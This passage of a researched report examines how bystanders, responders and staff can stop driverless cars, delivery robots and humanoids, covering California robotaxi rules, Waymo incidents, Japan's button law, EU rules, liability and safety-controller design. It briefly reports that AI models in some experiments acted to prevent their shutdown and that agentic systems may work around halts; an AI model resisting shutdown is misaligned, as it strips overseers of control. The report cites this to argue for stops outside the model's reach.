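There is little public evidence on whether companies meet the time limits. Companies must certify their own compliance before the DMV renews a permit or approves a larger operating area. On 14 August 2026, another regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for new areas and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026), but this approval did not test how quickly calls are answered. No measured response times appear to have been published since July.

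The best available figures come from before the law took effect. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California Assembly paper. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive. The senator's office describes the stops as about 1,500 stalled vehicles, but the same car may have stopped more than once.

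A rule about single calls is hardest to meet on a night like that, when the same problem affects every car. If a remote worker had needed three minutes to resolve each of the 1,593 stops, the work would have taken about 80 hours, or two hours for 40 people. The cars eventually completed their trips, and Waymo has since changed how they handle dead traffic lights. Preventing stops this way helps more than adding phone staff.

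A further law, signed on 30 September 2026, addresses the shortage of staff. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, complained on behalf of California's cities that companies didn't have to send anyone to the scene. Companies will have to send a technician immediately after a crash, an obstruction or a responder's request, according to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). They must also have enough network capacity for the most remote sessions they expect at one time. If a commercial car has no manual controls, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral, move it or switch it off for a responder.

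A court will be able to impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after a responder asks for a technician. The grass fire near Redwood City might not have qualified. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have given companies five minutes to clear a car that could still drive and required a manual override in every driverless commercial car, but the final version includes neither provision. The reporting rules may be more useful than the fines, because the DMV will publish each manufacturer's response statistics every quarter and cities will be able to check the companies' promises.

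### The Waymo that tried to pass the highway patrol

The new controls depend on somebody having time to contact the company. On 6 November 2026, highway patrol officers were running a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco, in which patrol cars typically weave across the lanes with their lights flashing to slow or hold the traffic behind them. Drivers are supposed to stay back, but a widely shared video shows a Waymo trying to pass the patrol vehicles, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

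An older Waymo help page says the system recognises police lights and sirens and pulls over as appropriate. On Highway 280, the system either failed to recognise them or made the wrong decision. An officer driving a patrol car to hold back freeway traffic can't easily call a hotline, identify one Waymo and wait up to 30 seconds for an answer. At 60 mph, a car covers about 800 metres in that time. Police can also issue the company a notice for the traffic violation, but this documents the mistake afterwards, and the law attaches no specific penalty to it.

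The day before, three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of the city. Similar incidents had occurred on 18 May. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones with workers present. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV acted after earlier corrective measures had failed. Waymo replied that the recent construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets but kept driving on ordinary streets.

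This was also a stop, applied to a whole fleet on one kind of road. It came six days after the Burlingame incident and nearly six months after the ones in May, too late to help the workers in those construction zones. But once in force, it covered every Waymo on every California freeway, and it didn't depend on anyone noticing a hazard or reaching a button. In 2023 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it had to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet. A regulator is likely to act sooner if it can order a smaller stop.

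### What a pedestrian can do

Pedestrians have no right to use the responders' phone line, and the law requires the voice link to work for "emergency response officials", which excludes passers-by. Emergency dispatchers count as officials, so a pedestrian can reach the company through 911. Suppose the call takes 10 seconds to connect and the pedestrian needs 40 to explain what is happening and where. The dispatcher then takes 10 seconds to dial the company, waits the full 30 for an answer and spends 20 identifying the car and having it stopped. The whole process takes 110 seconds, compared with the about four seconds that the dragging lasted in the Cruise collision.

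It is still worth calling after the car has stopped with somebody underneath. The most useful thing the pedestrian can tell the dispatcher is that a person is under the car and the car must not move. An identification number on the car speeds up the call. Government Fleet reported that Waymo's minivans displayed one on their front and rear windows in 2018, and that responders gave it when they called the hotline.

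Driverless cars are also designed to stop for someone in front of them, but relying on this is unsafe if the car is already malfunctioning. In 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that placing a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a driverless car. Anyone with a cone could do this, but it depended on a quirk of the software that a company might remove in an update. The method was also meant for stationary cars, and chasing a moving one to put a cone on it would be dangerous.

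A stop button on the outside of the car would be more dependable, but it could put passengers at risk. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* reports cases in which people outside a car threatened the riders. An attacker can already trap a passenger by standing in front of the car, and a latching button would keep the car stopped while the attacker walked round to the door.

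A more limited control might avoid most of this risk. If the car is already stationary, a button on the outside could keep it from moving for 30 seconds and open a voice line to a remote operator. The operator would check the cameras before extending or ending the hold. Someone trying to free a person from under the wheels would have more time and could talk to the operator. A harasser could misuse the button, but only briefly and with the operator watching. No driverless car company appears to offer such a control.

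### What carries over to walking robots

Humanoids will need the same two commands as cars, one to stay still and one to get out of the way. A robot that has fallen on someone should not try to stand up, just as the Cruise car should not have tried to pull over. A staffed phone line and a voice link would also work for humanoids, and a fire service would benefit if one call reached the operators of all the robots in a building.

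Orders to clear an area would need to change for humanoid robots. A car driving at 25 mph leaves a zone 200 metres across in under 20 seconds. A humanoid walking at 0.5 metres per second, the maximum speed China's new standards suggest near people, needs almost seven minutes and may get in the way of people fleeing in the same direction. In a burning shop, it would usually be better for the robot to step against a wall and sit down.

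Of the procedures for driverless cars, those for taking control are the hardest to apply to humanoid robots. An officer can sit in a Waymo's driver's seat and use the steering wheel and brake much as in any other car, but a humanoid has no driver's seat, and handheld controllers differ between makers. Responders also learn to make a car safe by securing it against rolling and disconnecting its batteries, but disconnecting a standing humanoid's batteries could make it fall on the firefighter. Once a 66-kilogram robot is lying on the floor without power, two firefighters can drag it out of a doorway, whereas a two-tonne car needs a driver or a tow truck.

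## Does any law require a stop that a passer-by can use?

Japan's rules for delivery robots come closest to requiring a stop that a passer-by can use. Since 1 April 2023, they have required small robots on pavements to have an emergency stop button that people can easily press from in front of or behind the robot. Most other laws on robots and AI give control of the stop to an operator, an appointed overseer or the authorities, or require a button without specifying who may press it.

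### Japan's push button

The rules apply to "remotely operated small vehicles", a class that Japan created when it amended its Road Traffic Act in 2022. Such a robot can be at most 120 centimetres long, 70 wide and 120 tall, not counting sensors and cameras. It must run on an electric motor, have no sharp projections and be unable to exceed 6 km/h. It follows much the same traffic rules as a person on foot and has to give way to pedestrians. A government summary of the amendment lists three requirements for its emergency stop:

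- A push button triggers the stop, and people can easily operate that button from the front and the rear of the vehicle.
- The button differs enough from its surroundings in lightness, hue or saturation for people to pick it out easily.
- Pressing it stops the motor at once.

These three lines would exclude several of the stops described in makers' manuals. An app-only stop would fail, and so would a button under a soft cover like Pepper's. Spot's button, at the back, would probably fail too, because someone in front of the robot can't easily reach it. A single button on the lid of a low robot could pass, since people can reach it from both ends.

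The wording also leaves gaps. It requires contrast but not the red and yellow of ISO 13850, so a dark blue button on a white robot would comply, although few passers-by would recognise it as an emergency stop. It sets no minimum height. It also requires the motor to stop rather than the robot, so a robot without brakes could roll on for a couple of metres.

Before a robot goes out, its user must notify the prefecture's public safety commission, the body that oversees the police. The notification covers where the robot will travel, where its remote operator is and the position of its emergency stop. A July 2025 government guide for farm robots also lists the shape of the stop device and a certificate that the robot has passed a safety review. The authorities therefore have a record of where each robot's button is, which could help them train officers, but pedestrians don't see that record.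 A Tokyo police notice to the public mentions that these robots must carry an emergency stop button, a notification number and a sign, but it doesn't explain where to find the button or when to press it.

The amended Act allows police officers to stop or move a robot to prevent danger. If the user breaks the law, the commission can issue instructions and keep the robot off the road until the user complies. The button rule doesn't specify who may press the button, so pedestrians have no express right to use it. But the operator is usually somewhere else, and requiring a button that people can reach from both ends of the robot makes little sense unless whoever is nearby may press it.

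### Six robots with legs

The definition of a remotely operated small vehicle doesn't mention wheels, but robots with legs have had trouble getting onto Japanese pavements. *Autonomous Mobility for Everyday Life*, from the large public research institute AIST, describes a trial in Aomi, a waterfront district of Tokyo, from October 2025 to March 2026. AIST invited companies and researchers to run their robots among the district's pedestrians. They entered 22 robots, 16 with wheels and six with four legs.

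The 16 wheeled robots got permission. According to AIST's slides on the trial, these robots went out more than 100 times, counting one robot on one day as one outing. The four-legged robots could have run only behind barriers, so the organisers gave up on using them.

No authority had found these six robots unsafe, but none would decide how to classify them. The local police station thought an ordinary application would do, but Tokyo's police headquarters wanted to know the robots' vehicle class and sent the organisers to the regional transport bureau. The bureau said that a four-legged robot wasn't a vehicle and asked the organisers which class they wanted. They proposed treating it as a remotely operated small vehicle with legs. The bureau replied that it had no precedent and couldn't judge, and the police then refused permission because the robots had no class. AIST could either fit wheels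 to the robots or fence them off.

Police had allowed legged robots in public before, but only behind barriers. In February 2024, a Spot robot patrolled at Chubu airport near Nagoya while people held ropes around it on all four sides or cones and bars kept passers-by out of its path. In November 2024, a robot of the same type ran behind cones around a building in Nagoya. Police had a stronger reason for caution at the airport because, according to its manual, the robot was meant for areas with restricted access, with no people present when it moved by itself.

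### The April hearing and the July plan

A working group of the Japanese government's regulatory reform council discussed the problem on 30 April 2026. According to the minutes, Yoko Sasaki of AIST argued that the robots could already walk well enough that researchers would learn little from a fenced trial, and that they needed to see what happens when people come close or cross the robot's path. Tohoku Enterprise, a Japanese company that supplies Spot, added that barriers prevent tests of how the robot reacts to several people and obstacles at once.

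Several members of the working group said that the police want evidence of safety before they allow a trial among pedestrians, but that only such a trial can produce the evidence. The National Police Agency replied that organisers can run a robot behind barriers first, then apply for a permit without barriers once the results show objectively that it is safe. The agency said that this was already possible and promised clearer criteria, but wouldn't give a date.

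The transport ministry doesn't regulate a robot as a vehicle if traffic law treats it like a pedestrian. Any other robot on a public road counts as a vehicle but, according to the ministry's slides, can get exemptions from vehicle standards in return for safeguards such as a speed limit, a fixed route or an emergency stop button. No walking robot had yet received such an exemption. The chair, Makiko Nakamuro, said that the police and the transport and industry ministries took strikingly different positions.

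On 21 July 2026 the cabinet adopted a regulatory reform plan that gave the police until the end of the year to revise their criteria for trial permits. Under the plan, the police are to assess robots by their size, top speed, emergency stop and behaviour when they fall or touch someone, rather than by whether they have wheels or legs. Walking robots that pose about the same risk as wheeled ones should be held to equivalent criteria. The police must also set out principles that could apply to future designs, such as robots that move like snakes.

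Equal treatment would mainly help small four-legged robots. An average humanoid, at 163 centimetres, is too tall for the existing class regardless of how it moves. The plan also covers only trials. For regular service, the government expects to revisit how traffic and vehicle law treat walking robots.

### When the motors hold the robot up

Stopping the motors at once is a reasonable rule for a wheeled robot that has brakes or is moving slowly. A legged robot relies on its motors to stay standing, so stopping them would make it drop or topple, possibly onto the person who pressed the button.

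This weakens AIST's case for treating its quadrupeds exactly like the wheeled robots. Its slides give "stops safely" as an example of a test that could apply to every shape of robot. That is a good test, but the rule in force for wheeled robots requires only that the motor stop immediately, and a walking robot could comply by collapsing. The minutes record no discussion of what the button would do to a robot with legs.

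The permit criteria for trials are more flexible. According to the National Police Agency's slides, a robot on trial needs an onboard emergency stop device, and must stop in a safe place if its radio link fails or lags. The slides don't specify that the motor must stop at once, so a robot that sits down before cutting its power could qualify. The criteria also don't require the device to be reachable from both ends. If the police copied the rule for wheeled robots into the new criteria, the button would be easier to reach but more dangerous to press. They could instead keep the requirement for access and contrast, and require the robot to stop travelling at once and lower itself before the power goes off.

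### Europe's overseers and exposed persons

In contrast to Japan's rule about motors, Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and that the system then halt "in a safe state". The safe-state requirement suits a humanoid far better, because a robot that falls on somebody has not reached a safe state. It is harder to inspect, though. An official can check in a minute whether a button is reachable from the front, but needs tests and expert judgement to decide whether a robot's final position is safe.

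The Act gives this control to "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". The organisation using the system must choose people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Bystanders are by definition untrained, so the Act gives them no claim to a stop. But it could help frontline staff. A restaurant with a high-risk robot would have to assign someone, who could be a waiter, to oversee it and make sure that person knew how to stop it.

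Many robots may fall outside the duty because their AI isn't high-risk. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, AI is high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring or border control. It is also high-risk if EU law requires an independent body to assess it as a product, or to assess a product in which it is a safety component. Carrying food along a pavement isn't a listed purpose. A machine-learning system that detects people and triggers a protective stop could count as a safety component. Software that only chooses a humanoid's dance moves probably wouldn't, even though those moves could hit a diner.

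The Act originally set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Under either timetable, the stop duty for AI built into machinery has not yet taken effect.

The EU's Machinery Regulation matters more for an ordinary robot, because it applies whether or not the robot uses AI. On 20 January 2027 it replaces a 2006 directive with much the same rule on emergency stops. A machine must have at least one emergency stop device, unless the device wouldn't reduce the risk or the machine is hand-held or hand-guided. The controls must be "clearly identifiable, clearly visible and quickly accessible", and must stop the hazard as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". The maker of a humanoid that falls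 over when stopped would have trouble meeting that last condition.

The regulation doesn't specify who should have quick access. It defines an "exposed person" as anyone wholly or partly in a machine's danger zone, which includes a pedestrian beside a delivery robot. Makers have to protect exposed persons, but not necessarily by giving them a stop button. For mobile machines that drive themselves, the regulation adds a "supervisor", who can stop the machine from a distance, restart it or move it to a safe position. A company could argue that its supervisor's screen is quickly accessible to the person who needs it. An injured pedestrian could dispute that, and the outcome would depend on the maker's risk assessment, as it does with the "others" in ISO 13850.

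### American, Korean and Chinese rules

US states have regulated delivery robots since Virginia passed the first such law in 2017. Florida's statute is fairly typical. A "personal delivery device" must have brakes that bring it to a "controlled stop", and a marker with the operator's name, contact details and an identification number. It may use the pavement only while its operator is actively controlling or monitoring it. The operator must carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance.

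Florida's law therefore leaves stopping the robot to the company. A pedestrian gets contact details, but a call to a remote operator could easily take most of a minute, and the insurance helps only after someone is injured. Legislators could require a button without changing much else, since the law already requires brakes and its phrase "controlled stop" describes what a passer-by needs better than Japan's wording does.

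South Korea has let certified outdoor robots use its pavements since late 2023. Its traffic law requires the person running such a robot to operate its controls correctly and not to endanger others. A separate law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, provides for an "emergency shutdown" (Perez's translation) of intelligent information services. A central government agency can ask a developer or provider to shut a system down to prevent urgent harm to people, and the company must comply unless it has a good reason not to. This could halt a fleet with a dangerous fault, but it is far too slow to stop a single robot that is hurting someone.

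China doesn't appear to have a national law that requires a public stop button on pavement robots. Cities license driverless delivery vehicles through local pilot schemes. China has adopted ISO 13850 as a national standard, GB/T 16754, but the T means it is only recommended, so companies don't have to follow it unless a regulation or contract requires it. Like ISO 13850, GB/T 16754 doesn't define the "others" who might need the button.

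| Rule | Operative words | Who gets the power to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, rules for remotely operated small vehicles | A push button easy to operate "from the front and the rear" (translated) | Nobody named for the button; police officers may stop or move the robot |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" | The trained person who oversees the system |
| EU Machinery Regulation | "clearly visible and quickly accessible" | Nobody named for the button; a supervisor for remote stops |
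| Florida, personal delivery devices | "controlled stop" | The company operating the robot |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | "emergency shutdown" | A government agency, through the company |
| China, GB/T 16754 | The same design principles as ISO 13850 | "Others" may include bystanders, but the standard is voluntary |

### Perez's survey of stopping laws

Older safety laws were often clearer about who should control a machine. In 1893 the US Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer driving the train "can control its speed", as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop*. Perez argues that a red button is only part of a stop, and that a law also has to settle who may use it, what evidence justifies using it and whose knowledge counts in that decision.

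Perez distinguishes four models of stopping. An escalator has a simple stop that anyone can trigger and that takes effect at once. A chemical plant needs a sequenced shutdown, because closing the wrong valve first can cause an accident. A railway has a networked stop, because halting one train affects the others. The fourth model is for agentic AI, software that acts on its own towards a goal. Control is spread over several companies and computers, so a stop in one place may leave the activity running elsewhere, and the system may work around attempts to halt it.

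None of these models fits every public robot. A wheeled delivery robot is similar to the escalator. A humanoid looks the same to a passer-by, but it has to get down before its power goes off. A driverless taxi that stops in a junction can block other traffic, as a stopped train can. A law based on the escalator will therefore produce good stop buttons for some robots and dangerous ones for others, as would happen if Japan extended its motor rule to legged robots.

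Perez studied how often anyone stops harmful AI by having two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 reported incidents, following a protocol fixed in advance. Roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible but didn't happen, what was missing was mostly the legal or institutional authority to stop the system for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and agentic systems.

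The finding on physical harms supports laws that require a control on the machine, because permission to stop a robot is of little use if the robot has no button. But the 80% figure isn't the chance that a dangerous robot will keep going, because the incidents cover all kinds of AI and the sample favours failures. A robot that somebody stops before it hurts anyone rarely becomes a reported incident. A short news story may also leave out a stop that happened. Using two models catches some coding errors, but both may misclassify a vague report in the same way.

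Some accidents also don't fit neatly under either missing authority or missing technology. When riders walked past a man trapped on a Boston-area escalator, there was a stop button that anyone could use, but nobody realized in time that they should press it. Requiring buttons on robots would fix the technical problem that Perez found, but bystanders could still fail to use them.

Perez also surveyed forty instruments of AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve afterwards or when the system may start again. The survey doesn't include Japan, whose button rule does the most for pedestrians but is part of traffic law, so a search limited to AI legislation would miss it.

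Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a way to stop an agentic system at each place where someone can halt it. For a robot, those places could include its body, the remote operator's desk and the company's servers. That would improve on laws that require a stop at only one of them, although somebody would still have to decide which control strangers may use.

### What can happen to the person who presses

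Under general American tort law, an owner who sues a stranger for pressing a robot's stop button normally has to show that the robot was damaged or that they lost the use of it for a substantial time. A ten-minute halt to a delivery is unlikely to be enough. If the company put a conspicuous button on the outside of the robot, the stranger can also argue that the company invited people to press it in an emergency.

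A person who presses the stop has less legal protection if this breaks something, for instance because a humanoid falls down some steps. American law lets a person interfere with another's property if they reasonably believe that this is necessary to protect someone from serious harm. This covers reasonable mistakes, but the person may have to pay for the damage. In the classic case, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), a ship's crew sensibly kept their vessel tied to a dock during a storm, and the shipowner still had to pay $500 for the damage to the dock.

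Paying seems fair when somebody sacrifices an innocent neighbour's property to save their own, but it is much harder to justify when the property is itself the danger. German law treats these situations differently. Under section 228 of the Civil Code, a person who damages a thing to avert a danger that comes from it acts lawfully if the damage is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger, and owes compensation only if they were to blame for the danger. Article 720 of Japan's Civil Code has a similar rule for imminent danger from another person's property. Either rule would suit a case where someone damages a robot because it is crushing a person's hand.

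These German and Japanese rules, however, apply only when the danger is real. Suppose a passer-by sees a humanoid robot gripping an elderly man's arm and presses the stop button, but the robot was helping the man to stand, and both the man and the robot fall. In Germany the special protection wouldn't apply, and liability would depend mainly on whether the passer-by had been careless. A court should take the urgency into account, and would probably ask what a reasonable person could have understood in a second or two. The passer-by can't be sure beforehand what the court would decide.

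Laws that protect rescuers may not cover a bystander who stops a robot either. In California, Lisa Torti pulled a colleague out of a crashed car, and the colleague later sued her, saying the rescue had worsened her injuries. In *Van Horn v. Watson* (2008), the state's Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead because it held that the law shielding rescuers applied only to medical care. The legislature extended the protection to non-medical care the following year, which would probably now include pressing a stop button to free someone. Other states' laws differ, and one limited to medical care might not protect a person who stops a robot.

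An injured person may have a better claim against the manufacturer. Under the EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, the maker of a defective product can't reduce what it owes the victim because a third party also contributed to the harm. If a humanoid's stop button predictably makes it fall on people, the victim could seek full compensation from the maker, though national law might let the maker recover part of it from the person who pressed the button. ISO 13850's principle that people shouldn't have to consider the effects of pressing would be a strong argument against letting the maker recover that money.

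Criminal law is mainly a risk for pranksters. Many American states have an offence of criminal mischief. In the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state laws, this includes purposely or recklessly tampering with someone's property in a way that endangers people or property. Repeatedly stopping a robot on a tram crossing could qualify. In Japan, a person who forcibly obstructs a business can face up to three years in prison. Someone honestly attempting a rescue lacks the intent that these offences usually require. The Model Penal Code also excuses an act that a person believes necessary to prevent a greater harm. This defence is unavailable if the person was reckless or negligent in judging the need and that level of fault is enough for the offence.

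In some countries, a bystander takes a greater legal risk by walking away than by stopping the robot. In Germany, people who fail to help in an accident can be jailed for up to a year if help was necessary and they could reasonably have given it. Pressing a marked button within arm's reach is an easy way to help. Most American states don't require strangers to help.

None of these delivery-robot laws appears to specifically protect someone who presses the stop by mistake. A robot law could start from London's escalator byelaws, which forbid only stops without reasonable cause. It could go further and say that anyone who reasonably believed a person was in danger doesn't have to pay for delays or damage to the robot. Companies would bear the cost of some false stops, but they can design the robot to reduce that cost, insure against it and use the camera footage to pursue deliberate pranks.

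## How could a general-purpose humanoid be made stoppable by anyone nearby?

An escalator does one job, so its designer can choose one response to the stop button. A general-purpose humanoid may chop vegetables in the morning and help a patient walk in the afternoon, and a way of stopping that is safe for one job may be dangerous for the other.

### Why one kind of stop isn't enough

Suppose the same model of humanoid works in a kitchen, on a hospital ward and in the street, and a stranger presses its stop button in each place.

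| Task | A good response | A dangerous response |
|---|---|---|
| Chopping vegetables in a kitchen | The arm halts and the hand keeps hold of the knife | The hand opens and drops the knife |
| Steadying a patient who is walking | The robot stands firm, like a handrail | The robot kneels or lets go |
| Carrying a parcel over a road | The robot gets off the road, then lowers itself | The robot sits down in front of traffic |

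To choose correctly, the robot needs information about what it is doing. That information is usually in the AI model running the task, but a fault in that model may be why someone pressed the button.

Testing every case would take too long. With 50 tasks, 20 kinds of place and 10 body positions, there are 10,000 combinations. Pressing the button 300 times in each, enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 100, would take 3 million trials. At one a minute, that is nearly six years of testing day and night. Simulation would shorten this, but Prather and Keller warn that the range of conditions to test is at the limits of what is practical.

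Learned behaviour makes old test results less reliable. Prather and Keller sketch a scale for how much of a robot's behaviour comes from learning, from robots whose every action was written by programmers to robots run entirely by learned software that keeps learning as it works. In a robot that keeps learning, a stop that worked in a test might go differently a few days later. A robot is easier to test if its learned software only chooses the next task and conventional software moves the joints.

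The people nearby also change. Another of their scales runs from robots kept apart from everyone, through trained staff and untrained people, to vulnerable groups such as children and patients. A hospital robot could go from being near trained staff to being near the most vulnerable group just by walking from the kitchen to a ward. Standard Bots' *Safety*, a page from a robot maker's manual, forbids using safety settings validated for an empty work area when a person could be inside it. The manual allows only authorised staff to change the settings and requires them to recheck the affected safety functions afterwards. A humanoid that changes rooms twenty times a day can't wait for a technician each time, so its maker would have to validate a few sets of limits in advance and have the robot use the strictest set whenever it can't confirm its location.

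### Keeping the stop out of the AI model's reach

A separate safety controller can stop the robot even if the AI model has failed. The model selects the robot's actions, and a motion computer turns them into commands for the joints. The safety controller is a simpler computer between the motion computer and the motors, and the stop button connects directly to it. When someone presses the button, the controller overrides these commands. The model can read the controller's status but cannot change its settings or software.

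Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stop run by the AI model works 99% of the time when the model is working properly, but only 50% of the time when the model has caused the emergency. If the model causes half of all emergencies, the stop works about 75% of the time overall. A separate controller that works 99% of the time in both cases is far better, even though the two stops look equally good in a demonstration. A small, fixed program is also easier to check than a large learned one, and engineers don't have to repeat all the stop tests whenever the maker updates the model.

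In some experiments, AI models have acted to prevent people from shutting them down, which is another reason to give the model no control over the stop. Landymore's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man* describes a hacked mower climbing onto a reporter's chest, so the controller should accept radio commands only from devices it can authenticate.

Separation is already common practice, according to *Beyond the Collision*, a Machine Design article by Nathan Bivans, technology chief of FORT Robotics, which sells safety controls for robots. Digit, the warehouse humanoid with a controlled emergency stop, also has a safety controller. But *Humanoid Robot Safety*, a page from Synapticon, which makes such controllers, warns that humanoids have no standard safety architecture that makers could adopt.

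A safety controller could give a humanoid a few seconds to kneel before cutting the power, and it could also soften a fall. Synapticon fitted a customer's humanoid with a controller that can handle up to 30 joint axes. If a fall is unavoidable, the controller makes the joints resist movement so that the robot comes down in a more controlled way. Softening a fall should require less knowledge of the surroundings than kneeling beside a person does, but Synapticon gives no impact forces or success rates.

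Bivans wants the safety system to use more information about its surroundings, because he thinks current systems are designed for the worst case and stop robots unnecessarily. He proposes a middle layer that assesses the situation and makes the robot slow down, take another route or pause before anyone needs an emergency stop. This could prevent many false stops, but it would make the safety system's software more complicated. The two approaches are compatible if the middle layer handles only automatic responses and the button bypasses it. A person who presses the button has already judged the situation, and the software could be wrong to override them.

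### A mild stop for everyone and a power cut for staff

With a two-level stop, anyone can make the robot pause and step back, but only trained staff can cut the power immediately. The pause is less likely to make the robot fall than a power cut, which staff can use as a last resort if the robot doesn't respond.

Some of the controls this would need already exist. The humanoid maker UBTECH tells staff to stop an out-of-control robot by pressing a button on the remote, which puts every joint into a "stiff stop". If that doesn't work in time, they should press the emergency button on the robot's back, which cuts the power. This is the wrong way round for a public place, because a stranger can reach only the button that may make the robot collapse, while the trained employee holds the remote with the milder stop.

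Stepping back isn't always safe either. A robot that is gripping someone's sleeve could drag them, as the Cruise car did when it moved after stopping. The robot should step back only if its sensors show that nobody is in its grip, under it or behind it, and otherwise hold still.

Under the standards, a public pause button that leaves the motors on doesn't count as an emergency stop, so giving it an emergency stop's red button and yellow background would mislead people. A maker could avoid this by having the public button make the robot stop, lower itself and then lose power. That is a category 1 stop, so it could qualify as an emergency stop. Staff would have a separate control that cuts power immediately.

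If the robot doesn't respond to the first press and no staff are nearby, the stranger needs another way to stop it. A second press could cut the power, but only if the robot is still moving dangerously two seconds after the first. This would make use of people's tendency to press again when a machine doesn't seem to respond. The safety controller would have to measure the movement without relying on the AI model. It would also need to distinguish a controlled descent from an attack, or a second press could cut the power while the robot was kneeling down.

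### Buttons on the wall, on the wrist and in the same place

The venue can also provide stop controls. The times below use the same invented figures as the earlier comparison of a body button and a phone app, in which the app took 16.8 seconds. They are based on someone walking 6 metres to a wall button at 2 metres per second, and an employee reaching a wrist button in half a second.

| Option | Time to stop | False stops | Cost | Main weakness | Status |
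|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level stop on the body | 4.5 seconds | More presses, but mild ones | Controller and extra testing | Arms may block the button | Two levels exist at UBTECH; public access to the milder one is a proposal |
| Wall buttons | 6.3 seconds | One press may stop several robots | Installation in every room | Useless in the street | Familiar in factories; a proposal for public humanoids |
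| Wearable for staff | 3.8 seconds | Accidental knocks | One per employee, plus charging | Flat battery, or left in a locker | Handheld stops exist; a wrist version is a proposal |
| Common position and symbol | 4.5 seconds, without a search | Easier for pranksters to find | Low per robot, but makers must agree | Clothes may cover it | An ISO sign exists; a shared position is a proposal |
| Automatic stop when staff are absent | No press needed | Frequent if only one person counts | Low if staff already wear devices | Presence doesn't guarantee attention | Heartbeat stops exist; linking them to staffing is a proposal |

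Wall buttons let people stop a robot without going near its arms. A diner across the room can press one while those beside the robot move away. ISO 13850 already lists entrances and exits as possible places for emergency stops. A person at the wall may not know which robot is causing the trouble, and choosing from a list would take too long, so each button should stop every robot in the room. It should trigger the mild stop, because one of the other robots may be holding a patient.

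Bivans also proposes a site-wide controller that decides which areas a robot may enter and slows it down when an area gets crowded. A venue could use the same system to keep robots out of any room where the wall button isn't working. But a failure of the central controller could halt every robot in the building. None of this would help once a robot goes outside to deliver a parcel.

Employees could wear a wrist button that sends a stop command to the robot, so they wouldn't have to search for a phone or get past the robot's arms. A raised rim would keep them from pressing it by accident when they lean on a counter. In Bivans' version of wearables, the robot instead warns people milliseconds before it becomes unstable. Another robot could use that warning, but a person needs far longer to react, so a stop button would be more useful to staff.

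Wearables could also make the robot stop when no staff are in the room. Suppose three waiters each spend 80% of their time in the dining room and come and go independently. All three would be away for only 0.8% of an eight-hour shift, or about four minutes. If the rule depended on a single waiter, the robot would be stopped for more than an hour and a half. In practice, the waiters may all leave at once to collect a large order, so the robot should have a short grace period before it goes to a parking spot and sits down. A robot on the street again needs a different method, because no employee is normally there.

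Makers could agree to put stop buttons in the same two places on every humanoid, such as the upper chest and between the shoulder blades, so that people could find one on any robot they met. A single button would be cheaper, but the robot could fall on that side and hide it. The agreement would help little at first, because people learn where to look only after seeing many robots with the same layout.

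### Drills, shifts and resets

Agilent's *BenchBot Robot User Guide*, for a laboratory robot, says users should learn how to stop the robot in an emergency before they start a run. A restaurant could train its staff at opening time. One employee presses the button on the robot's body, another tries the one on the wall, and both watch what the robot does, which also tests the equipment. A few drills should be unannounced, using an actor or a padded dummy, so that the manager can measure how long people take to notice and act.

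Annual training isn't enough where staff change often. If 60% of employees are replaced over a year, most of the team will have missed the last drill by the next one. With monthly drills, only about 5% will have missed it.

Staff also need to know what not to do. NExT Lab's *Operational Health & Safety* tells users of a robot dog never to try to restrain it physically, which is what the employees in Cupertino did with their humanoid. That advice is useful only if staff have another way to stop the robot. Hello Robot's *Robot Safety Guide*, for a wheeled research robot with an arm, requires close supervision of anyone nearby who hasn't read the safety information. In a restaurant, that rule would cover every diner, so at least one employee would have to spend almost all their time supervising while the robot was working.

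Each shift should have a named person who watches the robot, carries the staff control and knows who takes over during breaks. Everyone else should still be able to stop the robot without asking that person. The name could go on the rota next to the fire warden's, and the robot could be set not to start until the named person has checked in and tested the stop.

Far fewer people should be able to reset the robot than to stop it. Before resetting it, the named person should carry out the inspection that ISO 13850 calls for. After an injury, a second person should agree to the restart, because a shift manager with customers waiting has a reason to hurry. To free a trapped person, anyone should be able to release a locked joint without a reset, and doing so must not let the robot start again.

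Every press of the emergency stop should lead to a short report, even if it was a mistake. Useful details include the task, the software version, who was nearby, how long the stop took and the robot's final position. A single venue may learn little from its own reports. If a restaurant's robot works 3,000 hours a year and has one near miss every 2,000 hours, the restaurant sees one or two a year. A maker with 500 such robots would receive about 750 reports a year, enough to notice that a particular task or update was causing trouble. This works only if the maker wants the reports and acts on them.

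### The lawsuit against Figure

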